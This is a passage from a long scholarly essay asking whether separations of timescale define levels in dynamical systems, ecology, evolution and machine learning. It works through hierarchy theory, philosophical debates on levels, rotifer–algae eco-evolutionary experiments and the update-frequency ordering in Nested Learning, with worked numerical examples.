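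These methods find the fast directions, but someone must first decide how many there are. Zagaris and colleagues start by dividing the components into n fast and m slow ones, and the convergence proofs assume a spectral gap between the two groups. The theory can handle more than two levels if more small parameters are supplied. *Coordinate-independent singular perturbation reduction for systems with three time scales* (2019) uses two such parameters to separate fast, slow and "very slow" variables.

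### The modeller's choices

Even a perfect calculation of relaxation times depends on what one includes in the system. In Simon's building, the outer walls are the boundary because he chose them. If we add an unconnected object with a relaxation time of 45 to the system with relaxation times of 1, 2, 1,000 and 2,000, the ratio of 500 in the middle of the list becomes two ratios of about 22. Someone who requires a ratio of 100 between levels would then find one level instead of two, although nothing in the original system has changed.

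Excluding unconnected objects solves this problem, and examining one group at a time, as Yu and colleagues do, helps more generally. But the choice of boundary can also change the dynamics. Olsson explains that simulations of two proteins usually use a small volume of water to save computing time. The proteins are then highly concentrated and bind quickly, so methods that keep only the slowest motions may discard binding. In a larger volume, binding would take longer and might belong to the slow level.

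The modeller also chooses the variables, though mathematics restricts this choice. Olsson describes a variational principle for reversible systems, where the flow between any two states at equilibrium is equal in both directions. Apart from sampling errors, no choice of variables can make the slowest relaxation time look longer than it is. The two-state summary of the four-state chain, for example, made this time slightly too short. The variables that give the longest time therefore describe the slowest motion best. An extension of the principle covers systems that are not reversible.

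This makes some choices of variables demonstrably better than others, but in practice the evidence can be unclear. *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023) compares two ways of calculating relaxation times for the merged states of the protein HP35. One method nearly reproduced the relaxation times of the original small states, while a direct calculation gave times on average 40 per cent shorter than that method did. For two other proteins, *Uncertainties in Markov State Models of Small Proteins* reports that the longest relaxation time increased with the number of states in the model. A molecule's real relaxation time can't depend on how finely someone divides its shapes, so this trend is a sign that the model is unreliable.

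The third choice is how much error to tolerate. For the enzyme reaction, Eilertsen, Schnell and Walcher (2022), in *On the anti-quasi-steady-state conditions of enzyme kinetics*, require the slow relaxation rate near the resting state to be at most some fraction ρ of the fast one. They say the value of ρ is "up to deliberation", but that it should certainly be no more than 1/2 and perhaps no more than 1/4. After one slow relaxation time, the fast part of a disturbance has shrunk relative to the slow part by the factor e^(1 − 1/ρ):

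| ρ | Fast part remaining, relative to the slow part |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37% |
| 1/4 | 5% |
| 1/10 | 0.01% |

Eilertsen and colleagues chose ρ = 1/4 partly because earlier researchers had found an approximation acceptable at about that ratio. Nothing special happens at that value, unlike at ε = 1/4 in the earlier example, where the slow manifold disappeared.

The choice of cut-off can be quite informal. *Reduced chemistry for a gasoline surrogate valid at engine-relevant conditions* (2014) simplified a model of burning fuel using computational singular perturbation, with a cut-off for deciding which chemical species to treat as fast. A cut-off of 0.15 proved too large. A plot showed several jumps in the number of fast species as the cut-off changed, and the researchers chose 0.0001 based on one of these jumps and some trial and error. This made 65 species fast and left 148 others, with an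 error below their limit of 10 per cent.

### Graded boundaries

A modeller may have to choose the smallest ratio between neighbouring timescales that separates two levels, but this need not make the division arbitrary, because the result may hardly depend on the choice. For timescales of 1, 2, 1,000 and 2,000, any required ratio above 2 and up to 500 gives the same two levels. For 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, a required ratio of 2 gives five levels and anything higher gives one. Once we have fixed the system's boundary and variables, the range of required ratios that gives the same levels is a property of the system.

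Delvenne, Yaliraki and Barahona (2008), in *Stability of graph communities across time scales*, turn this idea into a test for networks. They imagine a walker moving at random along the links and score a division by how much more likely the walker is to be in its starting group after a given time than it would be by chance. For each length of time, they look for the division with the highest score. The most relevant divisions remain the best over a long range of times.

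In a network of 379 scientists linked by their collaborations, the method's best division for a walk of one step had 21 groups. Other divisions soon replaced it as the walk lengthened, and a division into five groups remained best over a much wider range of lengths. In purely random networks, the method finds no robust groups at any scale, according to *Markov dynamics as a zooming lens for multiscale community detection* (2011).

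This is a good answer to the objection that all divisions are equally good. But it doesn't determine how long a division must remain best to count, and a long duration is not always informative. Delvenne and colleagues note that it means little when a division into two groups lasts, since at very long times the best division of any network typically has one or two groups. They also had to use approximate methods, because finding the best division exactly is probably impractical for large networks.

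The reply is also weakest for intermediate cases. The two motions have relaxation times of 73.9 and 2.7 nanoseconds, so someone who requires a ratio of at least 10 will put them at different levels, while someone who requires 100 will not. They agree that the ratio is about 27 but disagree on how much error to accept.

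## Are levels defined by speed found in the world or chosen by the observer?

Someone who studies a forest can follow leaves responding to light over minutes, trees growing over decades or soils forming over millennia. Whichever process they choose, slower ones will look like a fixed background and faster ones like noise. Ecologists and systems theorists built hierarchy theory around this fact. Philosophers have since argued about whether levels defined by speed exist in the forest or are chosen by the observer.

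### Constraints from above and averages from below

In hierarchy theory, the process one chooses to study defines the focal level. Slower processes constrain it by setting conditions that hardly change while it runs, and faster processes affect it only through their averages. The biologist Stanley Salthe found these roles in an ordinary equation. The equation's form describes the focal process, its constants stand for conditions set by slower processes, and its variables represent things at the faster level that drives the process.

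The theorist Howard Pattee distinguished levels of control from levels of composition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A higher level of control limits what the processes below it can do. This distinction suits nested optimizers, since a genome limits what an animal can learn but is not composed of what the animal learns. Umerez (2016) also notes that hierarchical approaches in ecology and evolutionary biology use "levels" to mean more than parts inside wholes.

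The ecologist Robert O'Neill and his co-authors described the loss of fast detail as filtering in an influential 1986 book, which Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, discuss. A simple model shows how a filter of this kind works. Let x be the carbon in a soil, with a relaxation time τ of 10 years, and let u be the supply of new carbon, in suitable units:

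τx′ = u − x

If u rises and falls in a regular cycle of period T, x does too, but its swing is smaller by the factor 1/√(1 + (2πτ/T)²).

| Period of the cycle in supply | Share of the swing that reaches the soil |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.004% |
| 1 year | 1.6% |
| 10 years | 16% |
| 100 years | 85% |
| 1,000 years | 99.8% |

The soil averages out seasonal fluctuations and follows those that last centuries. The formula contains no boundary between the two, because the share of a fluctuation that the soil follows rises smoothly with the fluctuation's period, passing one half at about 36 years.

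The size of fast fluctuations affects any slow variable that responds to their square, as in the earlier example of averaging. O'Neill and his co-authors therefore went too far in concluding that any attempt to relate a large-scale property to the detailed behaviour of components several layers below must fail.

Hierarchy theorists differ on how much levels depend on the observer. The 1986 book claims that higher levels really change more slowly than lower ones. Timothy Allen, who co-wrote it, places "significant emphasis upon the observer in the system" in his description of the theory, which the P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory* reproduces. Salthe thought that processes in nature tend to separate by roughly a factor of ten in rate, because they would otherwise interfere with one another. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorists, for example, differ less than that in speed, so road layouts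 have to keep them apart.

These positions are compatible. An ecologist can choose soil carbon as the focal process, but whether the soil averages out seasonal changes does not depend on that choice.

### DiFrisco's argument for rates

In 2017 the philosopher James DiFrisco took up the ecologists' idea and argued that biologists should define levels by the rates of processes. He supports this partly by criticizing three other criteria.

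Levels are usually defined by composition, which puts a whole above its parts. This ranks a thing against its own parts, but not against the parts of anything else. Potochnik's *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* gives the example of an ecosystem whose parts include both an elephant and a particle of waste. If all the parts of a whole share a level, the elephant and the particle are at the same level. A sodium ion might change level when it passes from salt water into an elephant.

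Grouping things by their type of organization instead, with all cells on one level and all organisms on another, would put yeast cells and blue whales on the same level even though they have very different kinds of parts. DiFrisco adds that ranking organisms from single bacteria up to animal colonies does not order them as parts and wholes, because animals are not made of free-living bacteria.

Spatial size at least gives every object a place in an ordering, but objects of the same size can behave quite differently. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, observes that a dust particle and a bacterium both jitter in a fluid as molecules strike them, while a black hole of the same size would not.

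Rates are a better criterion because they directly affect how processes interact. Processes of similar speed can respond to each other from moment to moment. If their speeds differ greatly, the slower process stays nearly constant while the faster one changes, and it responds to the faster one's average behavior. Potochnik reports that DiFrisco connects this separation with stability because it prevents subsystems from interfering with one another.

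According to Potochnik, DiFrisco's proposal covers only the physiological processes that keep an organism's internal state steady. DiFrisco also says that a process rate "has no significance except in relation to other process rates" in the same local context. This restriction has the advantage of excluding an unconnected object whose relaxation time could fall in a gap between the others, because an object that interacts with nothing in the system is not part of that context.

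His scheme ranks processes rather than things, which also suits nested optimizers. A gene helps to build a trait within one lifetime and may evolve over thousands of generations, so the gene has no single speed, although development and selection may each have one. It remains unclear what counts as one process. An animal's learning, for example, could be one process or hundreds with different speeds. DiFrisco points to a similar problem in the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers judge a belief by the reliability of the process that formed it but cannot agree on how to tell processes apart.

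### Quasi-levels and nests

Potochnik and McGill, a philosopher and an ecologist, deny that nature has universal, discrete levels. They argue, in part, that interactions between organisms don't all pass through the same lower level. One organism can affect another through a molecule such as a pheromone, through a cell such as a gamete, or by eating it, which involves most of the body.

They also deny that larger systems always change more slowly. An ecosystem can disappear suddenly, while a new gene complex can take thousands of generations to evolve. Potochnik later added the example of old lead water pipes, where the solder in individual joints creeps slowly until the whole distribution system suddenly fails.

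These examples show that size and slowness don't always go together, but they are a weaker objection to levels defined by speed alone. In the water system, the slow creep may remove the settled state of the fast water flow, as a slow variable does to a fast one in the van der Pol oscillator.

Potochnik and McGill propose replacing levels with "quasi-levels", ranges of scale within which particular causes dominate. Whether a bird species lives in an area depends on chance arrivals at a scale of a few metres, on other species at a slightly larger scale, on habitat at tens to hundreds of kilometres, and on climate at nearly continental scales. A pattern can even reverse as the scale changes. The ecologist John Wiens described two bird species whose numbers vary in opposite directions at a scale of 10 metres, because they compete for nesting sites, but rise and fall together at 10 kilometres,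 because both prefer coniferous forest.

Quasi-levels also depend on the question. In some years trees produce all their seeds in one large burst, which is called masting. A single squirrel eats too few acorns to affect the evolution of masting, so the relevant interaction is between one tree and a population of squirrels. But if the question is how fast oaks and squirrels move north as the climate warms, the difference in size between an oak and a squirrel hardly matters, because squirrels carry the acorns and the two species disperse over similar distances. Potochnik and McGill stress that the difference in scale does not depend on anyone's interests. Interests affect only where one draws the boundaries, which must still follow how the causes under study behave.

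Potochnik's later chapter goes further. She requires that a concept of levels allow comparisons between different things, and she finds that composition, mechanism, size, speed and several other relations all fail this test. In her view, DiFrisco's criterion produces "nests rather than levels" because it can rank processes that interact, but the ranking has no bearing on processes elsewhere, or even on unrelated processes in the same organism.

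She also doubts that levels are a useful rule of thumb. She argues that outside influences shape local behaviour more often than people expect, and that believers in levels mistake a structure they have imposed for one they have observed. She allows that some parts of the world may have levels, but wants advocates to demonstrate it case by case.

Nests may be enough for nested optimizers, since the aim is to separate two processes that interact. Her argument is stronger against comparisons between systems. Buckman matches gradient descent with human evolution, while Amodei places pre-training between evolution and human learning. If rates rank only processes that interact, measuring speed cannot settle which of them is right.

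### Peaks of regularity

Wimsatt gives levels a much stronger standing, describing them as "local maxima of regularity and predictability". He expects a graph of regularity and predictability against size to peak at atoms and molecules, with lower, broader peaks among larger things. He accepts that some things fall between the peaks, including the jittering particles, which may be dust or bacteria and have little in common beyond their size and motion.

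To show that levels are not a matter of convention, he considers a deliberately absurd scheme in which a new level begins whenever the number of parts doubles. If levels were up to us, this would be a simple and elegant choice. In an embryo it works for the first few cell divisions. Then the cells specialize and stop dividing in step, and some types die and need constant replacement. The number of cells in a many-celled organism is no more likely than chance to be near a power of two. The doubling scheme therefore picks out groups that have little significance in nature. This is good evidence that some ways of dividing things into levels are worse than others, though not that only one is right.

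Another of Wimsatt's criteria fits differences in speed well. If A responds to B only as part of an average, while B responds to A as an individual, then A is at the higher level. Soil responds to a day's weather as part of an average over years, while each day's plant growth depends on the particular soil beneath it. Wimsatt thinks this criterion is probably sufficient but not necessary, because many properties of a whole depend on how its parts are arranged, not just on their average.

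Wimsatt considers a level real if it is robust, meaning that several independent methods detect it. If composition, size and speed often disagree, as Potochnik argues, a level defined only by a gap in relaxation times may have no support from composition or size. Different measurements of speed could still confirm one another, for example if a system's natural fluctuations gave the same relaxation times as deliberate disturbances. Wimsatt also finds that in much of psychology and the social sciences, causes are so densely connected that levels disappear, a condition he calls a "causal thicket".

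Defining levels by speed has one advantage over Wimsatt's general definition, which is that relaxation times can at least be counted once someone has chosen the system and its variables. Wimsatt's definition depends on counting the regularities at a given scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how anyone would do that.

The philosopher Markus Eronen, a co-author of that entry, would replace talk of levels with better-defined notions such as scale and composition. An account of nested optimizers would then give each one's relaxation times and describe which process sets the conditions for which, without sorting the optimizers into levels.

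Little would be lost by dropping the word "level" and listing the speeds in order. "Level" implies that one can predict a group of variables while treating the others as fixed or averaged. An ordered list of speeds does not guarantee this, but anyone who also reports a gap in the list and a bound on the error has made the same claim. Eronen's view allows for peaks of regularity at some scales, and in 2018 he and Daniel Brooks defended levels as a heuristic for structuring scientific problems.

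### The bathtub

Speed can also affect which variables count as causes. Weinberger shows this in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* with a bathtub example from Simon and Yumi Iwasaki. Water runs in from a tap and out through a drain. The depth determines the pressure at the bottom, and that pressure and the drain's size determine the outflow.

To put numbers on it, suppose that each centimetre of depth holds 10 litres and that 1 litre a minute drains out per centimetre of depth. With an inflow of 12 litres a minute, the water settles at 12 centimetres, and the depth has a relaxation time of 10 minutes. Starting from there, three changes have these effects:

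| Change | Depth and outflow just afterwards | Depth and outflow an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Pour in a 10-litre bucket | 13 cm, 13 litres a minute | 12 cm, 12 litres a minute |
| Double the drain's capacity | 12 cm, 24 litres a minute | 6 cm, 12 litres a minute |
| Raise the inflow to 18 litres a minute | 12 cm, 12 litres a minute | 18 cm, 18 litres a minute |

Just after a change, the outflow depends on the depth and the drain. An hour later, it equals the inflow regardless of any change to the drain.

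Weinberger identifies causes using Simon's rule that, in a set of equations, a cause has to be solved for before its effect. In the short run, the depth's value comes from outside the equations, and the depth determines the pressure, which helps determine the outflow. At equilibrium this order reverses. The inflow determines the outflow, the outflow and the drain determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the depth.

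Two operations connect such descriptions. Equilibration means assuming that a variable has already settled, and exogenization means treating a slow or weakly affected variable as given from outside. They closely resemble the two simplifications of singular perturbation theory, which put the fast variables at rest or hold the slow ones fixed.

Weinberger's other example is a wheat field. Rainfall is an external cause of the harvest over several years, but over a century farming affects the climate, so rainfall is partly an effect as well. Similarly, an outer optimizer could count as a fixed condition over a short period but as something the inner optimizer influences over a long one.

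### A relation between a system and a timescale

Weinberger argues that causal representations are built from assumptions about which variables are external or independent, and that the facts behind these assumptions are themselves relative to a timescale. On this view, the relativity does not belong only to the representation, and a complete description would not avoid it.

The bathtub supports him. Two people who ask about the outflow an hour from now have to agree that doubling the drain's capacity will make no difference to it, because the tub determines the answer once they have chosen the hour. The answer depends on the chosen time without being a convention, just as a hill's visibility depends on which village it is viewed from.

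The limits of the relation depend on how much error one accepts. If 10 per cent is acceptable, one can treat a disturbance in the depth as unchanged for about the first minute and as gone after about 23 minutes. At 1 per cent, the limits are 6 seconds and 46 minutes. Between those limits, neither simplification is accurate enough.

Two processes can be divided into levels only if their relaxation times, τ₁ and the longer τ₂, are far enough apart. For the fast process to settle to within 10 per cent before the slow one has moved by 10 per cent, 2.30τ₁ must be less than 0.105τ₂, so τ₂ must be more than about 22 times τ₁. If both thresholds are 1 per cent, the ratio must exceed about 460.

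These thresholds are stricter than the quasi-steady-state approximation requires, because that approximation lets the slow variable move. In dividing the system into levels, the observer chooses the tolerance, and the system determines whether any interval meets it.

### What the disagreement is about

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a level. In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed a single ladder of six levels for all of nature, from elementary particles to social groups. Potochnik still requires comparisons between different things, which DiFrisco gives up. If levels had to apply across all of nature, speed would fail as a criterion, because the ratio between the rates of two unconnected processes doesn't affect either process. But separating evolution from learning in one species doesn't require a single ladder for all of nature.

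The two sides are closer on whether levels must be discrete. Potochnik and McGill treat scale as continuous and let researchers place boundaries on it, while Wimsatt expects peaks but accepts that some are blurred and that some things fall between them. Both positions allow for intermediate cases, so they differ over how common clear cases are. This is an empirical question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it open for biological systems.

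They disagree most sharply about relativity. Because quasi-levels depend on the question, Potochnik and McGill do not expect them to have ontological significance. The bathtub example shows that relativity to a timescale alone doesn't justify that conclusion. But the oak and the squirrel differ from the bathtub, because masting and northward spread can both take many generations. The two questions involve different variables, the number of acorns eaten for masting and the distance acorns travel for spread. To ask whether evolution and learning are on separate levels, one therefore has to name a trait and an environment as well as a timescale, since another trait may involve other variables with other relaxation times.

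## Do evolution and learning run on separate enough timescales?

It seems obvious that evolution is slow and learning is fast. Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, made differences of this kind part of a general theory in which evolution is itself a form of machine learning. The theory has seven principles. The first introduces something to optimize, and the next three concern speed and levels:

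- Every evolving system has a loss function, which evolution reduces.
- Its variables change at many different speeds.
- Wide "frequency gaps" separate these variables into distinct levels.
- The slower variables are enough for a statistical description of the faster ones.

The loss is roughly an organism's error in predicting its environment, and a lower loss means higher fitness. Frequency gaps resemble spectral gaps, but they concern how fast variables change rather than how fast they settle.

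Vanchurin and colleagues distinguish environmental, phenotypic and genetic variables. The environment often changes within milliseconds to seconds. An organism's traits respond within minutes to hours. For example, a bacterium that runs out of glucose switches on the genes for digesting galactose. Genetic change takes longer because a mutation usually needs many generations to spread through a population.

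Whether a variable counts as background, adapting or constant depends on a timescale τ that the observer chooses. Variables that change much faster than τ form a fluctuating background, those that change over about τ adapt, and much slower ones count as constant. Over one lifetime, traits adapt while the genome stays constant. Over thousands or millions of generations, the fast-evolving parts of the genome adapt and only its conserved core stays constant. Variables can be sorted this way even without wide gaps between their timescales, as with relaxation times of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the three classes are not evidence of three levels.

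### Are the gaps a result or an assumption?

Vanchurin and colleagues include the gaps in their list of principles but also call them generic consequences of learning. For support they cite *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, in which Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. After about 3,000 passes through the data, they continued for another 200 and recorded how much a few randomly chosen weights changed. Changes of intermediate size followed a power law, so doubling the size reduced the frequency by the same factor anywhere in that range.

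A power law has no preferred scale, so it gives little reason to expect gaps between timescales. It doesn't rule them out, though, because the measurements are of the sizes of changes, not the relaxation times of different variables. The one clear separation, between fast neurons and slow weights, was built into the model.

Vanchurin and colleagues also argue that observers could not exist without gaps. An animal can judge whether water is safe to drink from its colour and smell, without knowing anything about molecules. If the small-scale details always mattered, nothing could survive without first discovering the laws of physics. At most, this shows that observers will find themselves in a world with gaps, not that learning produces the gaps or that one lies between learning and evolution. Vanchurin and colleagues expect further gaps to arise through phase transitions, but as the theory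 stands here, the gaps are an assumption.

Treating variables that hardly change as slow raises another difficulty. In the theory, a trainable variable is effectively constant if changing it would raise the loss steeply, and neutral if changing it would barely affect the loss. Under gradient descent with learning rate γ, a small disturbance shrinks by a fraction γλ at each step, where λ is the curvature of the loss. If γ is 0.01, an effectively constant variable with λ = 10 has a relaxation time of about 10 steps, and a nearly neutral one with λ = 0.01 has a relaxation time of about 10,000 steps.

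Ranking the levels by relaxation time therefore reverses the theory's order. A conserved gene can look the same after a million generations because selection removes harmful mutants quickly, not because the gene responds slowly.

### A separation by construction

Friston, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics*, also treat development and behaviour as fast and evolution as slow, but they say explicitly that the separation comes from their choice of method. Their grouping operator collects variables into "things", such as organisms, according to which variables influence which. A reduction operator then keeps only the features of each thing that change very slowly or not at all during its life, such as its genotype. These features become the variables of the next scale up, where a whole lifetime passes in an instant.

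Friston and colleagues' main result assumes that evolution has reached a steady state in which the probability of a genotype is proportional to the probability of the life history it produces. Under this assumption, an organism's development and behaviour follow a form of gradient descent on a measure of how improbable its present course is for an organism of its kind. Its genotype follows a noisy gradient descent on the same measure, added up over a lifetime. They interpret the first, faster process as inference and the second, slower one as learning. They consider the assumption plausible but do not examine when it holds.

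This account can't show that evolution is slow enough to form a separate level, because the reduction operator selects slow variables by design. It does help with the fourth test, whether levels correspond to optimizers. Friston and colleagues point out that eigenvectors alone could separate fast from slow motion, but the resulting combinations of variables wouldn't resemble individuals or populations. Finding individuals and populations also requires looking at which variables interact.

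### How strong selection would have to be

A simple model gives a number for the gap between learning and selection, which neither theory does. Suppose one genotype's growth rate exceeds another's by s per generation. The ratio of the fitter genotype's numbers to the other's then grows by a factor of eˢ each generation. Once the fitter genotype has nearly taken over, the other's share shrinks with a relaxation time of 1/s generations.

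| Advantage s | Relaxation time, in generations | Generations to rise from 10% to 90% | Generations to rise from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,400 | 13,800 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 440 | 1,380 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 | 138 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 14 |

What an animal learns for itself must settle within its lifetime, if it settles at all. With the 10 per cent tolerances used earlier for the bathtub, selection's relaxation time must be about 22 times as long as learning's. A skill with a relaxation time of one twentieth of a generation (a year if a generation lasts 20 years) meets this requirement if s is below about 0.9, which covers all but the most extreme selection. A skill with a relaxation time of a whole generation meets it only if s is below 0.045. If both tolerances are 1 per cent, the limits on s fall to about 0.043 and 0.002.

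Evolution and learning usually run on separate enough timescales when selection is weak or learning is quick, but strong selection on a slowly learned skill can make their timescales similar. Knowledge passed between generations may take longer than a lifetime to settle, which brings the timescales even closer.

Vanchurin and colleagues go too far in writing that genetic change is always orders of magnitude slower than changes in traits. In a microbe that divides every hour, a genotype with a selection coefficient of s = 1 rises from 10 to 90 per cent of the population in less than five hours. That is within the minutes to hours they give for changes in traits.

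### Why adaptive dynamics lets populations settle first

Evolutionary theorists often assume a different separation of timescales, between evolution and changes in population size. Adaptive dynamics is a set of methods for studying how traits evolve when each trait's success depends on which others are present. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and Von Festenberg, 2013) identifies two basic assumptions, that the existing population has settled by the time a new mutant appears and that the mutant's growth rate while it is still rare determines its eventual fate.

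These assumptions simplify the calculation. Suppose individuals have a birth rate r and a death rate dn, where n is the population size. The population settles at n = r/d. A rare mutant with birth rate m then grows at the rate m − d(r/d) = m − r, so it can invade only if m is greater than r. If the population were still changing, the mutant's growth rate would also depend on when it appeared. Treating the population as already settled is the quasi-steady-state approximation, with population size as the fast variable.

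Champagnat, in *A Microscopic Interpretation for Adaptive Dynamics Trait Substitution Sequence Models*, proved when this picture is correct for asexual organisms. Let K be a number proportional to the population size and u the scale of the mutation probability at each birth. As K grows, u must satisfy

e^(−VK) ≪ u ≪ 1/(K log K) for every V > 0

The upper limit on u keeps new mutants from appearing while an earlier one is still spreading. Mutants appear at a rate proportional to Ku, and a successful one takes a time of order log K to take over, so Ku log K must be small. If K is a million, then ignoring constants, u must be far below about 7 in 100 million. The lower limit makes the next mutation arrive before a rare run of births and deaths carries the population far from its settled size.

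The theorem also requires that the population start with a single trait and that no two traits can coexist for long. If several genotypes are already present, selection can begin without waiting for a mutation.

### Rotifers and algae

In 2003 the ecologist Takehito Yoshida and his colleagues tested that case by growing algae in laboratory cultures with rotifers, microscopic animals that eat them. Some cultures contained a single algal clone, so selection had no genetic differences to act on. Others contained several clones, and the clones that were better at resisting being eaten were worse at competing with other algae.

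With one clone, the populations went through short cycles in which the rotifers peaked about a quarter of a cycle after the algae. With several clones, the cycles were long, and rotifers were scarcest at about the time algae were most abundant. The team's model had predicted both patterns.

The trade-off explains the difference. When rotifers are numerous, the resistant clones survive best, and the rotifers starve although algae are plentiful. Once rotifers are rare, the better competitors spread again and the rotifers recover. Van Velzen and Gaedke (2018), in *Reversed predator–prey cycles are driven by the amplitude of prey oscillations*, describe this in terms of "effective" prey, the amount that predators can catch and use. Predators still lag the effective prey by a quarter of a cycle, so if the effective prey lags the total prey by another quarter, the predators lag the total by half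 a cycle.

Population counts can hide evolution. In the rotifer–algae experiments reported in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, the swings in different algal genotypes almost cancelled out, so the total number of algae stayed nearly constant while the rotifers rose and fell. Someone who counted only totals could have concluded that the rotifers didn't depend on the algae. The paper also notes that other explanations for the long cycles, such as changes in the algae's nutritional quality, had failed.

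Later experiments also found evolution on ecological timescales. In *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction*, rotifers lived with algae at several salt concentrations. When the algae included both a defended and an undefended clone, the rotifers declined and then recovered. When the prey could not evolve, the rotifers only declined or only increased. At one salt concentration, rotifer growth up to day 8 was higher where the undefended clone had increased more during the first four or five days.

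Bacteria provide a somewhat slower case. *Outer membrane changes enable evolutionary escape from bacterial predation* describes an experiment that put *E. coli* through 15 rounds of 24 hours with predatory bacteria followed by 16 hours of recovery. Escape therefore evolved within 25 days, or at most 15 times the length of one round.

These experiments show that natural selection, the outer process in the usual picture, can act fast enough to cause change while processes that theorists often treat as settled are still changing. None of the experiments measured learning.

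### What is left when the gap closes

In the cultures with several clones, population size and clone frequencies don't form separate levels by timescale. The same total number of algae can lead the rotifer population to grow or decline, depending on which clones are common, so an accurate model has to track population size and clone frequencies together.

Evolution and population growth are still distinct processes when they run at similar speeds. In Yoshida's single-clone cultures, population growth continued without evolution, and comparing these cultures with ones that could evolve showed what evolution contributed. Similarly, an experimenter could prevent selection by breeding every animal equally, or prevent learning by keeping experience from the animals, even if selection and learning ran at the same speed. Losing the speed gap therefore removes a way of simplifying the system, but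 the optimizers remain distinct.

The order of speeds can even reverse. Piltz, Veerman and colleagues (2016), in *A Predator-2 Prey Fast-Slow Dynamical System for Rapid Predator Evolution*, made evolution the fast variable and three population sizes the slow ones. In their model, q is the predators' evolved preference, from 0 if they eat only the second prey to 1 if they eat only the first. With p₁ and p₂ for the two prey populations in suitable units,

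εq′ = q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₂)

The predators' preference moves towards whichever prey is more abundant. While predators eat mainly the first prey, the second multiplies until it is more abundant, and the preference eventually switches. Piltz and colleagues proved that such cycles exist when ε, the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one, is small enough. In their simulations, the cycles kept their pattern even when evolution and population change had comparable speeds, so a fast–slow model can sometimes be useful even when its assumption of separate timescales fails.

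The switch happens some time after the second prey becomes more abundant. Dividing the equation by q(1 − q) shows that the logarithm of q/(1 − q) changes at a rate of (p₁ − p₂)/ε. The preference for the first prey therefore disappears only when the second prey's accumulated lead has cancelled the first prey's earlier lead. This is true however small ε is, so the present population sizes alone don't determine when the next switch will occur. The preference also depends on the past, as the position of the fast variable does in the van der Pol oscillator.

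Predators can also switch prey by changing their behaviour, with no genetic change. An equation of the same form could describe that process, so how fast a preference changes would not be enough to tell whether it was learned or evolved.

Coevolution makes adaptation harder to detect from population cycles. In the simulations in *Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution*, rapid adaptation in both predator and prey could produce the same cycles as no adaptation. This was largely due to a feedback between the prey's defences and the predator's countermeasures, which models that assume separate timescales may not capture.

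### Levels of selection and levels of speed

Biologists use "level" in another sense when they speak of levels of selection, which they distinguish by what reproduces rather than by how fast it reproduces. Genes, cells, organisms and groups can each be a level of selection if they reproduce, differ from one another and compete. For example, selection among the cells in a body favours those that divide fastest, while selection among bodies favours control over cell division.

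Larger reproducing units are often slower, but not always. According to Vanchurin and colleagues, single-celled organisms have generation times from about an hour to thousands of hours. The slowest therefore take more than six weeks to reproduce, while a rotifer, an animal with about a thousand cells, can reproduce within days. A genome is much smaller than the body it helps to build, yet it usually changes more slowly. Friston and colleagues describe units that become both larger and slower at each step up, but this follows from how they group and reduce the variables.

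A new level of selection can also begin to form quickly. Some algae protect themselves from rotifers by growing in colonies too large to swallow. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* studied ten strains of the alga *Chlamydomonas*, each with and without rotifers, for six months, or about 450 generations at an estimated 0.4 days each.

Two levels of selection can even act at the same speed. Suppose a mutation gives cells a growth advantage of 0.01 per cell generation of one day, but gives the bodies that carry it a disadvantage of 0.5 per body generation of 50 days. If we ignore how the mutation is distributed within and between bodies, selection on cells raises the mutation's log odds by 0.01 a day, and selection on bodies lowers them by the same amount. The mutation's frequency therefore stays constant, although selection acts at both levels.

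## Which levels does the criterion find in a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning program's code specifies exactly when each variable changes, whereas biologists have to estimate how fast a trait evolves. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues use these update schedules to divide a model and its training into levels. They describe the system as a set of optimization problems, each with its own variables, objective and stream of data, and rank the problems by update frequency. This gives a definite division, as the first of the four tests requires. It is less clear whether variables at the fast levels settle while those at the slow levels barely move.

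### An ordering of clocks

Behrouz and colleagues take one update step on one data point as the unit of time. Component A is faster than component B if it changes more often per unit. If both change equally often, A counts as faster if computing B's state at a given step requires A's state at the same step. If they change equally often and neither depends on the other in this way, they share a level.

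Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in language models, has two levels under the criterion. It stores what it has read in a matrix M. For each token (a word or part of one), the trained weights produce two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and M becomes M + vkᵀ. Behrouz and colleagues show that this update is one step of gradient descent on an objective that improves as Mk lines up with v. During training on a text of L tokens, M changes L times while the weights change once, so M is the faster level.

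The rule doesn't require M to settle, and here it never does, because each step only adds to M and a disturbance early in the text is still there in full at the end. M therefore has the higher update frequency but an infinite relaxation time, at least until the text ends. Some later designs multiply M by a factor slightly below 1 at each token, so that old entries fade. A factor of 0.99 gives a relaxation time of about 100 tokens and a factor of 0.999 about 1,000, yet M changes once per token in every case. Nested Learning therefore orders variables by update frequency rather than relaxation time.

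Ordinary attention is closer to the theory of slow manifolds. It directly calculates a weighted average of the stored values, which is the exact solution to a regression problem. A gradual process would only approach that solution. Behrouz and colleagues give attention an infinite update frequency. In singular perturbation theory, this means its relaxation time is zero, so it is always at rest. The feed-forward blocks, which hold much of what a model learned in training, have an update frequency of zero once training ends.

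The definition also allows levels without nesting. *Nested Learning* leaves open whether the optimization problems in a nested system depend on one another. Two unrelated networks training on separate computers, one updating twice as often as the other, would therefore form a nested system with two levels. DiFrisco's restriction to processes that interact would exclude this case.

### A model with many frequencies

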